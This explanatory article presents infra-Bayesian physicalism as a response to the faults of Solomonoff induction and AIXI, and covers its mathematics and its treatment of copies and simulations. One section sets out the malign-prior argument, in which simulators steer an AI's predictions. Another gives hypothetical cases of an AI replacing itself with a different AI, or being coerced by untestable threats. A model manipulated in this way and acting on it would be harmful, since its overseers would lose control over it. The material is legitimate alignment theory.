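# Infra-Bayesian physicalism on self-location, copies and simulations

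## Why do Solomonoff induction and AIXI go wrong about the agent's place in the world?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) is a formal theory of agents that are part of the world they model. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, and Alexander Appel published it in 2021. In most mathematical theories of rational agents, the agent sits outside its environment and predicts only what it will observe next. A physicalist agent instead starts from a description of the whole universe and looks for where, if anywhere, that universe runs the agent's source code. The theory can therefore address two old puzzles, which are what to expect when there are several copies of oneself and how seriously to take the idea that one lives in a simulation.

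Kosoy and Appel developed the theory to address faults they saw in Solomonoff induction, the standard mathematical ideal of learning, and in AIXI, the ideal agent Marcus Hutter based on it.

### The Solomonoff prior and AIXI

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, is a method for predicting how a sequence will continue. Its hypotheses are computer programs that output sequences, or probabilities for sequences. Before any data arrive, the Solomonoff prior gives each hypothesis a weight of about $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of its shortest program. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the prior favors simpler hypotheses, in line with Occam's razor. As data arrive, Bayes' rule eliminates programs that contradict them and redistributes the weight among the rest. No computer can do this exactly, because no algorithm can determine which programs will ever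 produce an output.

AIXI adds actions and rewards. At step $k$ of a life that lasts $m$ steps, it chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}(r_k+\dots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program $q$ that returns a given series of observations and rewards when run on a universal computer $U$ with the agent's actions as input. Each program is weighted by $2^{-\text{length}}$. The rest of the formula averages future reward over those programs and picks the action with the highest average. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents this as a mathematical solution of the AI problem, though more a definition than an algorithm.

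In this formula, the programs $q$ take actions as input and output observations, and none of them contains AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is running him. Such an agent is called Cartesian, after Descartes' split between mind and matter, and the line between it and its environment is called the Cartesian boundary.

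Real agents have no such boundary. Kosoy told Filan, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that the classical picture leaves out the agent's origin, its possible destruction, and the chance that something in the world will modify it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, named the problem of learning without this boundary "naturalized induction".

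An agent inside the world also has to work out which part of the world it is, since a complete description of the world can still leave open which observer the agent is. This is the problem of self-location, and philosophers usually approach it with one of two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer reasons as if she were randomly selected from all actual observers of her kind. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she reasons as if she were randomly selected from all possible observers, which favours worlds with many observers in her situation.

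### Why the laws of physics predict no observations

A program for the laws of physics outputs the history of a universe in terms of quantum fields or whatever turns out to be fundamental, but an agent with a camera receives pixels. The laws contain no reference to the camera, so on their own they give no probability to the next pixel and are not yet a hypothesis in Solomonoff induction. To become one, they need a bridge rule, which is additional code that finds the agent in the simulated universe and translates the physical state there into the agent's observations. For an agent like AIXI, the rule must also translate actions back into physics.

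Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, makes the same point with an extreme case. Writing the binary numbers one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) gives an endless string that contains every finite pattern, including a complete record of our universe. A very short program produces this string and so, in a sense, describes everything. But we can't use it to predict anything until we specify where in the string we are, which takes as many bits as the record itself. Hutter therefore scores a theory by the length of the program $q$ that generates the universe plus the length of the program $s$ that extracts one observer's data from it.

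Hutter estimates that specifying $s$ takes about 111 bits: 75 for the Sun's index among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 for the Earth among eight planets, and 33 for one person among 7 billion. Picking one item out of $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. He calls these penalties tiny. His rough estimate for the standard model of particle physics with gravity is 20,000 bytes of program, or perhaps a tenth of that with the best coding, so at least 16,000 bits. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rule probably takes more bits to specify than the laws of physics.

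The two estimates measure different things. An index into a list of people works only if someone has already defined "person" in terms of particles and made the list, and it doesn't specify how a retina or a camera turns light into data. Most of the length that worries Kosoy and Appel comes from that translation. Nobody has written out a full bridge rule and counted its bits, so their claim about its size is a judgement. The faults below don't depend on the exact figure, though the last one requires the rule to be long enough to leave room for shortening.

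### Four faults

A bridge rule that reads a stream of bits off a robot's camera has to give the camera's position and a way of turning the state of its sensor into bits. A rule that reads bits off a clump of dust in outer space has to give the dust's position and a way of turning the arrangement of its grains into bits. The two rules are about equally long, so the Solomonoff prior treats being the robot and being the dust as about equally plausible, and the agent needs data to tell them apart. Yet anything that reasons about our universe runs on some machine or brain inside it. The blog post *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* attributes the problem to Solomonoff induction having no bias towards hypotheses on which something computes the predictor. The programs in the prior describe where the data come from but not what is doing the predicting.

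Suppose someone throws a towel over the robot's camera, and every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that physics carries on as before. A rival hypothesis adds that when all the pixels go black, the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, takes a new value. This clause adds little complexity for a Cartesian agent, because "all pixels black" is a very simple event in the language of its observations. If the clause takes 20 extra bits, the rival has a weight of $2^{-20}$ relative to ordinary physics, or odds of about one in a million. The two hypotheses agree on every frame before the towel covers the camera, so earlier experience can't change those odds.

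One in a million is a small probability, but there is a clause like this for every simple pattern of pixels and every consequence one could attach to it, and their combined probability can be much larger. Even for a single clause, one in a million looks absurdly high compared with the probability physics would give it. Writing the same exception into the laws of physics would mean specifying this camera, in this place, in terms of quantum fields. If that took 1,000 bits, the odds would be $2^{-1000}$. The Cartesian agent needs far fewer extra bits because its hypothesis already includes the bridge rule. A physicalist hypothesis has no such rule, so it can't shorten the description this way.

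Theories of origins raise a different difficulty. We count it in favour of evolution that it explains how we came to exist. Suppose two theories fit all the observations equally well, but one makes the appearance of beings like us nearly certain and the other gives it a chance of one in a billion. Most people would favour the first by a billion to one. A Cartesian hypothesis assigns probabilities to observations given actions and takes the agent's existence for granted. The agent's existence therefore has probability one under every hypothesis and cannot favour one over another. An agent using such hypotheses can count fossils as evidence for evolution, but not its own existence.

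This objection is less clear-cut than the others, because some hypotheses in the Solomonoff prior do lose weight for giving the agent an unlikely origin. If a program simulates a random universe from its beginning and then searches it for the agent, it outputs nothing in the runs where no agent forms, which lowers its weight. But the framework doesn't require a hypothesis to start before the agent does, and Kosoy and Appel object that the question of origins has no meaning in Cartesian terms.

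The last fault is the strangest, and the argument for it comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Imagine a universe with simple laws in which intelligent beings evolve and want to influence ours. They know that someone here is building a powerful AI that predicts with the Solomonoff prior. They simulate what the AI sees and write the result into some part of their own universe that is very easy to describe, for which Kosoy's example is the analogue of electron spins. The AI now has two hypotheses that fit its data equally well:

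- our physics, plus a long bridge rule that ends at the pixels of one camera;
- the simulators' physics, plus a short bridge rule that reads off the spins.

If the simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter in total, the prior favours it by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. The AI is then almost certain that it is in the simulation, and the simulators can choose what it expects to happen next. Kosoy gives 100 bits as a possible figure, not a measurement. The simulation hypothesis is shorter because it explains why the data come from this machine and not from a dust clump, namely that this machine is the one worth attacking. On the ordinary hypothesis that fact is arbitrary, so the program has to spell it out.

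Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which restates Christiano's argument, points out that a lawful universe can take very few bits to specify. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid world, already lead to very rich behaviour. According to *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, the simulation hypothesis saves bits only if the simulators' laws are shorter than the description that picks out one predictor on one planet in our universe. The hypothesis can leave out most of that description because the simulators only bother with decision makers. But their universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early (a very late date takes many bits to write down), and contain beings with a lot of computing power who care about universes they will never touch. Each important moment that passes without interference is also evidence against the hypothesis.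 The post concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

### Does fast learning repair the damage?

The standard defence of Solomonoff induction is that a long bridge rule hardly matters, because the method learns it quickly. If the true hypothesis is a deterministic program of $K$ bits, including the bridge rule, that program alone contributes $2^{-K}$ to the prior probability of the true data, so this probability never falls below $2^{-K}$, however long the data run. Each time the method gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, the probability of the whole sequence at least halves, which can happen at most $K$ times. A bridge rule of 1,000 bits therefore adds at most 1,000 bad predictions, and a video camera delivers that many bits in a small fraction of a second.

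Kosoy and Appel accept the error bound, which is a theorem, but deny that it settles the matter, because an agent needs more than a low number of errors. In their example, an agent must enter a password and gets a reward only if it is right. A password of $n$ binary digits takes just $n$ bits to describe, but the time needed to find it grows as $2^n$. For 20 digits there are about a million candidates, so an agent that tries them one by one needs about half a million attempts on average. This doesn't contradict the error bound, because the agent predicts "wrong password" each time and is nearly always correct, but it gets no reward while it searches. On their view, a long bridge rule may hamper practical learning algorithms far more than the ideal bound suggests.

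Their other reply concerns hypotheses that agree until a decisive moment. The towel and simulation hypotheses both match ordinary physics until then, so the data that quickly eliminate the junk hypotheses don't eliminate these two. The bound allows for a mistake when they finally diverge, and it doesn't limit how much harm that mistake does. Kosoy's example is an AI that expects a catastrophe unless it replaces itself with a different AI. It does so, and by the time the prediction fails, the new AI is in charge. An agent that chooses its own actions can do even worse. Filan described a version in which the simulators threaten disaster if the agent ever departs from a set policy. The agent never does, so it never finds out that the threat was empty.

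AIXI has this weakness even without simulators. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI makes few errors in total as it learns to predict its environment, but it keeps the bias of its prior indefinitely because it explores too little. The paper constructs universal priors under which AIXI misbehaves drastically. So the defence works for a passive predictor whose errors all do little harm, and it gets weaker as single errors do more harm or as the agent's choices determine more of what it observes.

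### What the theorems cover

Mathematicians have proved less about the Cartesian boundary than the confident claims about it suggest. One simple result is that the environments AIXI considers do not include any that contain a second AIXI. Its hypotheses are all lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate their probabilities from below, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI itself is not lower semicomputable.

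Wyeth and Hutter tested the most direct repair. Their "joint AIXI" applies the Solomonoff prior to the whole sequence of actions and observations, so that one set of laws can explain both. They proved that even in one of the easiest environments possible, which repeats each action bit back as the next observation, there are sequences of actions for which the agent's predictions never settle on the right answer. The proof relies on an adversary that picks a sequence of actions no computer could generate. When they rescaled the probabilities to sum to one at each step, the agent learned every deterministic environment, even against an adversary. It is not known whether this extends to environments with chance in them, or whether joint AIXI would ever choose actions like the adversary's itself.

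Wyeth and Hutter view reflective AIXI more favorably. This design, from MIRI researchers, uses a special oracle to bring the agent and its environments to the same level of computability. Its main limitation is that it still assumes unbounded computation. None of these results concerns the length of a bridge rule, and Wyeth and Hutter treat infra-Bayesian physicalism as out of scope. The case for the four faults therefore still rests on the informal arguments above.

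### UDASSA: keeping the prior and pricing the observer

One response accepts that it takes bits to locate the observer and builds a theory of self-location on that fact. Wei Dai proposed the idea on a mailing list in the late 1990s, and Hal Finney and Christiano later developed it. It is called UDASSA, from "universal distribution" (another term for the Solomonoff prior) and "absolute self-selection assumption". UDASSA applies the prior directly to the question "which observer am I?" It gives an observer a weight of about $2^{-(W+L)}$, where $W$ is the number of bits that describe the world and $L$ is the number that locate the observer in it.

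Suppose that a world contains $n$ identical copies of an observer, all equally easy to find. Finding the group takes $L$ bits, and picking one copy out of it takes $\log_2 n$ more. Each copy then has weight

$$2^{-(W+L+\log_2 n)}=\frac{1}{n}\,2^{-(W+L)}$$

and the $n$ copies together have weight $2^{-(W+L)}$, exactly what a single observer would have had. With 1,024 copies, each costs 10 more bits and weighs 1/1,024 as much. Copying an observer in this way leaves unchanged the total probability of having that observer's experiences, whereas under SIA the copies would count $n$ times.

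The result depends on how the program labels the copies. Suppose a coin toss decides between one room, labelled 0, and two rooms, labelled 0 and 1, with an identical person in each room. If the program must always state a one-bit label, all three people have equally long descriptions, and the world with two of them gets double weight. Labels can also differ in length. In binary, 1 takes one digit and 1,000,000 takes twenty, so if length were all that mattered, a person who couldn't see her room's number should think she is about 500,000 times likelier to be in room 1 than in room 1,000,000. This steep decline gives an infinite world full of copies a finite total weight, whereas a rule that treats all copies alike can't spread its probability over them. But it is hard to see why a room's number should affect how likely a person is to be in it.

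UDASSA also still needs a bridge rule. The $L$ bits must still specify an observer in a world described in the language of physics, where dust is as easy to point to as a robot, and a simulated copy with a shorter address still gets more weight than the original. Kosoy and Appel drop the address and have the agent look for itself using its own source code, which it already has.

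## How does a physicalist agent find itself in the world?

An agent searching a universe for its own source code needs a way to test whether that universe runs a given program. Kosoy and Appel's test depends on a kind of uncertainty that ordinary probability can't express, so they start with a different theory of belief.

### Beliefs judged by their worst case

An ordinary Bayesian agent holds a single probability distribution, while an infra-Bayesian agent holds a convex set of them, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also in the set. The infra-Bayesian agent judges each plan by its worst expected result across the set and picks the plan for which that result is best. When the distributions assign different probabilities to an event and the agent has no odds for choosing between them, it has Knightian uncertainty about that event.

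Kosoy illustrates the use of the set with an example in a conversation with Filan. A source emits one bit a day, and the agent has a good theory of the even days but no idea about the odd ones. A Bayesian agent has to assume something about the odd days, such as fair coin flips. If a third of those bits are actually ones, no hypothesis in its prior fits, and Kosoy points out that this can also prevent it from learning the pattern on the even days. An infra-Bayesian agent can include every distribution for the odd days in its set. The true distribution is then in the set, so the agent's expected result is at least as good as the worst case over the set. An agent inside the world always has gaps like this, because it can't hold a full model of something larger than itself.

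Kosoy and Appel measure results as losses, so the worst case is the largest expected loss. For a belief $\Theta$ and a loss function $f$,

$$\Theta(f)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\sum_x\theta(x)f(x)$$

The weights in each $\theta$ may add up to less than one, and lowering any of them gives another member of the set. This lets the agent delete an outcome from a belief without redistributing its probability among the others.

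### A joint belief about programs and physics

Let $R$ be a finite set of programs whose outputs come from a finite set $\Sigma$. A computational universe $y$ assigns an output to every program, and $\Gamma=\Sigma^R$ is the set of all such assignments. For example, three programs with one-bit outputs give $2^3=8$ computational universes. Only one of the eight is mathematically correct, but an agent that hasn't run the programs may not know which. Programs that never halt are also assigned an output, which causes no problems because no physical event could contradict it.

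Each hypothesis also has its own set $\Phi$ of physical states, where a state can be a complete history of the universe. One hypothesis might describe the world using atoms and another using quantum fields. A physicalist hypothesis $\Theta$ is an infra-Bayesian belief about pairs $(y,x)$, with $y$ from $\Gamma$ and $x$ from $\Phi$. Suppose a laptop is about to display the result of a long calculation. The agent knows neither the result nor the number that will appear on the screen, but it expects the two to match, and $\Theta$ includes that expectation.

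### When does a universe run a program?

Kosoy and Appel propose that a universe runs a program if the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. The laptop passes this test. If the world would look the same whatever the output, the agent has no grounds to conclude that the program runs.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism represents which programs the universe runs with a set $\alpha\subseteq\Gamma$ of the computational universes compatible with the physical facts. If every member of $\alpha$ gives a program the same output, the physical world determines that output and the program counts as realized. For two programs that each output one bit, $\alpha=\{00,01\}$ means that the universe runs the first and not the second. If $\alpha=\{00,11\}$, the physical world determines that the two outputs match but not what they are, so a list of running programs can't always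 describe the situation.

The bridge transform, written $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$, turns a belief about pairs $(y,x)$ into a belief about triples $(y,\alpha,x)$. It contains every weighting $\theta$ of triples that meets two conditions:

1. All the weight lies on triples with $y\in\alpha$, so the actual outputs are among those the physical facts leave open.
2. For every function $s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$,

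$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi_{y\in\alpha}\;(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\theta\;\in\;\Theta$$

The formula, read from right to left, describes a three-step test. The first step replaces each $y$ with $s(y)$ and leaves $\alpha$ and $x$ unchanged. The second deletes any triple whose new $y$ falls outside $\alpha$. The third drops $\alpha$ from the remaining triples. The original belief $\Theta$ must allow the result.

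In the laptop example, suppose a program can output 0 or 1. It outputs 0, the screen shows 0, and we test $\alpha=\{0,1\}$, which would mean that the program doesn't run. Let $s$ change every output to 1. Nothing gets deleted, and the result is an output of 1 with a screen that shows 0. The hypothesis rules that out, so $\alpha=\{0,1\}$ fails and $\alpha$ has to be $\{0\}$. If the laptop is switched off, the same change gives an output of 1 with a blank screen. The hypothesis allows this, so $\alpha=\{0,1\}$ passes.

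Kosoy and Appel say they didn't originally arrive at the definition through this intuition, and that they justify the definition mostly by its mathematical properties. For example, they prove that forgetting $\alpha$ after the transform returns exactly the original belief.

The test also handles partial dependence. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.8 if a program outputs 0 and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 1, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output. The two distributions over (on, off) are $(0.8,0.2)$ and $(0.3,0.7)$. Their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is

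$$d_{TV}=\tfrac12\bigl(|0.8-0.3|+|0.2-0.7|\bigr)=0.5$$

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* shows that for a one-bit program, the highest probability of "not realized" that the transform allows is $1-d_{TV}$. Here that is 0.5, the overlap of the two distributions (0.3 for "on" plus 0.2 for "off").

To see why, suppose the output is 0. We label the overlap with $\alpha=\{0,1\}$ and the remaining 0.5, all of it "on", with $\alpha=\{0\}$. Changing the output to 1 deletes the part labelled $\{0\}$ and leaves weights of 0.3 for "on" and 0.2 for "off", which fit within $(0.3,0.7)$. If we had labelled 0.4 of the "on" weight with $\{0,1\}$, the change would have left 0.4 for "on", but the hypothesis allows at most 0.3.

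A simple mechanism would produce the same numbers. Half the time, the lamp ignores the program and comes on with probability 0.6. The other half, it displays the program's output, on for 0 and off for 1. The figure of 0.5 is only an upper probability. The lower probability is zero because the transform never rules out that a program runs somewhere unnoticed, which has awkward consequences for what the agent can prefer.

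### Why one probability distribution is not enough

If an agent is certain that $2+2=4$, its hypothesis excludes every pair with a different output, so $\alpha$ can contain only the correct answer. The computation of this sum then counts as running even in an empty universe.

Spreading the probability over many outputs helps only a little. Suppose a program has a million possible outputs, all equally likely, and nothing physical depends on it. Its probability of not running should be one. But the function $s$ that changes every output to the same value moves all the weight labelled "physics settles nothing about this program" onto one output, which the hypothesis gives a probability of one in a million. So the weight on that label can't exceed one in a million. Kosoy summarizes this by saying that on Bayesian hypotheses more or less all programs are always running. Knightian uncertainty removes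 the cap, because the hypothesis is then a set of distributions, including one that puts all its weight on that output.

A drawback of this is that any mathematical fact a hypothesis takes for granted counts as physically settled. Kosoy and Appel ask whether this makes realization a matter of the agent's opinion. They reply that an agent that has learned a fact is part of the physical world, so the world now contains a record of that fact. They leave a formal account of this to future work.

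### Looking for one's own source code

The agent's source code $G$ is a program that takes a history $h$ of past actions and observations and returns the next action. Any program can obtain its own code through a standard trick called quining, so the agent can reason about which histories the universe runs $G$ on.

Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers the computation $G(\text{red room})$, whose output is either "lift the left hand" or "lift the right hand". If the physical world would look different depending on that output, the universe runs $G$ on that input, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent doesn't need the position of its eyes or a rule for turning light into data.

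To choose what to do, the agent compares policies. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every history, and its loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{pol}}(\pi,\zeta)=\bigl(\mathrm{Br}(\zeta\ltimes\Theta)\cap\top_{C^{\pi}_{\mathrm{fair}}}\bigr)(L)$$

Here $\zeta$ is a prior over the hypotheses. To compute $\mathrm{Br}(\zeta\ltimes\Theta)$, the agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis, drops the physical states and averages the results. The set $C^{\pi}_{\mathrm{fair}}$ contains the pairs $(y,\alpha)$ in which the agent behaves according to $\pi$, and the intersection removes all other pairs. The function $L$ assigns a loss to each pair, so the loss depends on what programs output and which of them run. For a selfish agent, only the histories on which $G$ runs matter.

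The agent has to transform each hypothesis before it averages them. Suppose the screen shows a program's output under one hypothesis and the opposite under another. The program runs under both hypotheses. If the agent averaged them with equal weight before transforming them, the screen would be equally likely to show 0 or 1 whatever the output, and the program would no longer count as running.

The agent needs Knightian uncertainty here too. Suppose it gave itself a 90% probability of going left and a 10% probability of going right, with a loss of 1 either way. To evaluate "left", it would delete the cases where it goes right, leaving an expected loss of 0.9. Evaluating "right" the same way would give a loss of 0.1, so the agent would prefer going right merely because it had thought that unlikely. With Knightian uncertainty about its own output, each option keeps its full weight and both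 losses are 1.

The agent chooses its policy in advance and never formally updates on what it sees. However, the action a policy prescribes for a red room can change the loss only in universes that run $G$ on a red room, so an agent that sees red acts as if it had excluded the other universes.

### Which runs does the agent answer for?

The simplest rule, which requires $G(h)=\pi(h)$ on every history, would make learning impossible. Someone could run the agent's code with invented memories, and the agent would have to account for those runs too, so it could never rely on its own memory.

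Kosoy and Appel's "fair" rule limits the agent's responsibility by imposing $G(h)=\pi(h)$ only if the universe also ran $G$ at every earlier point in $h$, and each run returned the action that $h$ records. Suppose an agent remembers seeing a red room and lifting its left hand, and now sees a green room. It is responsible for its next action if the universe really ran $G$ on the red room and the output was "left". If someone started the program at the green room with a made-up past, or gave it a memory of lifting a hand it would not have lifted, the agent treats that run as outside its control. A night's sleep between the rooms makes no difference, because the rule depends on the sequence of inputs, not on the passage of time.

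The agent also has a computer for running experiments, and the rule excludes histories in which that computer gave wrong answers. Kosoy and Appel call the whole definition tentative. Their only supporting result is that $C^{\pi}_{\mathrm{fair}}$ depends only on what $\pi$ does on histories it could reach.

### Recovering the Cartesian case

A theory without a Cartesian boundary should still give the right answer where a boundary exists. Kosoy and Appel start with a Cartesian belief $W$, which assigns to each policy a set of distributions over destinies. A destiny is a complete sequence of actions and observations. They turn $W$ into a physicalist hypothesis by using destinies as the physical states and policies as the computational universes, with Knightian uncertainty about the policy.

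A given destiny fits every policy that would have taken the recorded actions along the way. These policies agree on the histories that occurred and can differ on all others. So the bridge transform finds that the universe runs $G$ on exactly the histories that happen. From this, Kosoy (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, proved that

$$\bigl(\mathrm{pr}\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_W)\cap\top_{C^{\pi}_{\mathrm{fair}}}\bigr)(L_{\mathrm{phys}})=W(\pi;L)$$

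The left side is the policy's physicalist loss, where $\mathrm{pr}$ drops the physical states, and the right side is its Cartesian loss. A second result covers agents with a general-purpose computer, as long as the programs on it don't depend on the agent's choices.

The theorem assumes that what happens along a history doesn't depend on what the agent would have done elsewhere. If a predictor simulates the agent in a situation that never arises, the two theories give different results, because a selfish physicalist agent counts the simulation as something it experiences.

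### The dust clump and the towel

A Cartesian agent starts out finding the robot and the dust clump about equally plausible, but a physicalist agent considers the dust only if the arrangement of the grains depends on what $G$ returns. With enough ingenuity one could decode a film from the grains, but their arrangement would be the same whatever $G$ returned.

Kosoy and Appel conclude that physicalist hypotheses incur no penalty for a bridge rule. This argument has a gap, because a hypothesis still has to link $G$'s outputs to physical events such as the movement of a robot's arm. If the laws of physics already imply the link, it adds no length to the hypothesis, but if the link has to be stated separately, it brings back some of the length of a bridge rule. Kosoy told Filan that the prior should begin neutral between all such links and let evidence narrow them down. But in 2021 she and Appel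 left the definition of a simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses to later work, so nobody could calculate from their theory how much smaller the penalty is.

In the towel example, a physicalist hypothesis can still contain the clause about black pixels, but it has to identify that event. It can do this either by describing the camera in terms of physics or by referring to $G$ running on a history of black pixels, which means writing out $G$. Kosoy and Appel estimate that this lengthens the hypothesis by about the length of the agent's source code. If the shortest version of the code is 100,000 bits long, the odds of the clause are about $2^{-100000}$, compared with $2^{-20}$ in the Cartesian example. By the same estimate, an agent with very short source code would have much less protection against such clauses.

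The theory also treats an agent's existence as evidence. If the agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of existing under some hypothesis, its choice of policy affects outcomes in only a billionth of that hypothesis's weight. A rival hypothesis under which the agent almost certainly exists therefore influences the agent's choice far more.

### Could AIXI learn physicalism by itself?

In 2021 Kosoy and Appel argued that AIXI could not discover and adopt a physicalist way of predicting its observations, even though the Solomonoff prior contains every computable way of predicting them. A physicalist prior has to include the agent's source code, and AIXI has none because it is uncomputable. They extended the argument to computable agents. An agent that scores highly under the Solomonoff prior must have long source code, so a hypothesis that includes this code starts with a tiny weight and needs a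 lot of data to overcome this. The penalty also applies in the other direction, so an intelligent physicalist agent gives little initial weight to the view that it stands outside the world.

Kosoy qualified this answer in her 2022 conversation with Filan. A Cartesian agent with access to a computer might find a short program on it that does the same thing as the agent's own code. In her toy example, the computer has an oracle that determines which programs halt, so it can run AIXI as a short program, and AIXI can use that program to state a physicalist hypothesis. Some Cartesian agents might therefore arrive at physicalism on their own. Kosoy still expected that starting with physicalism would be an advantage, and thought that analysing such agents would require the theory even then.

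### What is known about learning

Kosoy and Appel did not prove any regret bounds in 2021. A regret bound limits how much more an agent loses than it would have lost had it known the true hypothesis from the start. Kosoy expected a simple bound to hold when an experiment that causes the agent little loss can reveal which universe it is in. Without such theorems, the claim that physicalist agents learn faster remains a conjecture, and the fair rule has not yet had its most important test.

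Later theorems mostly concern infra-Bayesian learning in general. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies repeated choices among options whose payoffs are described by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. In one special case, it bounds total regret over $N$ rounds by roughly a constant times $\sqrt N$, so the average regret per round approaches zero. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) continues this work, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) considers when such learning is computationally feasible. None of these papers is about an agent that looks for its own source code. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest remaining gap in the physicalist theory.

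An obstacle for every theory of learning agents is that an agent may have to make an irreversible choice before it can learn which environment it is in. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of two environments. In the first, a certain first move leads to permanent heaven and any other move leads to permanent hell. In the second, the results are reversed, so no policy does well in both.

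To avoid such traps, Kosoy proposes having a physicalist agent learn about mathematics instead of physics. The agent first simulates possible plans on an internal computer, then writes the program that will act in the world. Kosoy assumes that experiments on the internal computer have no side effects that matter. Her proposal defines successful learning for such an agent, but it doesn't include an algorithm that provably achieves it.

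## What does the theory say about copies, Sleeping Beauty and simulations?

A physicalist agent locates itself by determining in which histories the universe runs its source code. For each history, the answer is yes, no or a probability, but never the number of times the code runs. This affects several old puzzles about duplicated and simulated observers.

### Identical copies

Filan asked Kosoy whether her theory distinguishes a universe with one copy of the agent from a universe with ten. She answered that it doesn't, and that the number of copies isn't well defined. Her argument starts with an AI running on two servers in different rooms, which most people would count as two copies. In the next case, the servers are side by side in one room. After that, a single computer replaces them and computes every byte twice to guard against random errors from cosmic rays. Another case is one ordinary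 computer with thicker wires. Somewhere in this series two copies become one, but it is unclear where.

The number of copies doesn't appear in the mathematics either. If the physical world determines what the source code $G$ returns in a red room, every computational universe in the set $\alpha$ contains the same output for $G$ in that room. A second machine running $G$ on the same input determines the same output, so $\alpha$ doesn't change.

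The thick-wires argument shows only that the count of observers has no sharp boundary. Vague counts can still be compared, since two heaps are more than one even though "heap" has no sharp boundary. But the self-indication assumption (SIA) multiplies a world's probability by the number of observers in it, so it needs an exact number, and there may only be a vague one.

Barlow (2024), in *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers*, describes experiments with identical robots that keep no memories from one day to the next. He leaves open whether waking one robot twice differs from waking two robots once each, because the answer depends on what an observer is. For a physicalist agent, the two cases are the same if the robots run the same code on the same inputs. If one run sees a red room and another sees a green room, they count as two copies under the theory because their histories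 differ.

### Existence as evidence

A world affects the agent's choice only to the extent that it runs the agent's code. Suppose an agent considers two worlds equally likely. The first certainly runs its code, and the second runs it with probability 0.01. A decision that reduces the loss by one unit wherever the code runs reduces the expected loss by $0.5\times1=0.5$ through the first world and by $0.5\times0.01=0.005$ through the second. The first world therefore has 100 times as much weight in the agent's choice.

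If the first world contained a trillion identical copies of the agent, SIA would multiply this ratio by a trillion, but for the physicalist agent it would still be 100.

At the other extreme are worlds that run the agent on every possible history. In a large enough universe, chance alone might produce a brain or a computer in every possible state. Every observation would then occur somewhere, whatever the laws of physics, so it is hard to see how any observation could be evidence about those laws. Kosoy and Appel answer that such worlds typically have little influence on the agent's choice, because everything happens whatever the agent does, and so its policy hardly changes the loss. The agent can therefore disregard these worlds without having learned that they are improbable. There are exceptions, such as a loss that depends only on the agent's actions and not on its observations, but Kosoy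 and Appel consider them contrived.

This approach most closely resembles a rule from the statistician Radford Neal. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) argues that we should condition on everything we remember, but only in the form "someone with these memories exists", without adding "and that someone is me".

In his example, an experiment is equally likely to have any number of subjects from 1 to 20. Each sits alone and tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you conditioned only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, the probability would be 0.0093 that you are the only subject and 0.069 that there are twenty. But you also condition on everything else you remember, such as your school, your taste in music and your opinion of rice pudding. The chance that any given subject matches all this is a tiny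 $\epsilon$, so the chance that one of $n$ subjects does is very nearly $n\epsilon$. The probability of $n$ subjects is then $n/210$, which is 0.0048 for one subject and 0.0952 for twenty. Each additional subject is another chance for someone like you to exist, so the result matches SIA even though the rule never counts duplicates.

Physicalism avoids SIA's conclusion about exact duplicates, but not always its conclusion about worlds with many different observers. Kosoy and Appel don't discuss such worlds, but the result follows from their definitions. In a standard objection to SIA, a philosopher chooses between a theory on which the universe contains about ten trillion intelligent species and one on which it contains about ten. SIA makes the first theory a trillion times more likely before any astronomical observations. Suppose each species has a chance of $10^{-20}$ of giving rise to this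 agent with this history. The agent then has a probability of $10^{-7}$ of existing under the first theory and $10^{-19}$ under the second, so the ratio is still a trillion. It approaches one only if both theories make the agent's existence nearly certain.

### When copies have different experiences

If the universe runs the agent on several histories, the agent needs a way to combine them into one loss. For a selfish agent, which cares only about its own experiences, Kosoy and Appel propose

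$$L_{\mathrm{phys}}(y,\alpha)=\min_{ha\in X_{y\alpha}}\;\max_{d\,:\,ha\sqsubseteq d}L(d)$$

Here $X_{y\alpha}$ is the set of experienced histories, each consisting of a history $h$ and the action $a$ that the agent took at the end of it. A destiny $d$ is a complete life, and $L(d)$ is its loss. For each experienced history, the maximum is the loss of the worst complete life that could follow from it. The minimum is the lowest of these losses across all experienced histories.

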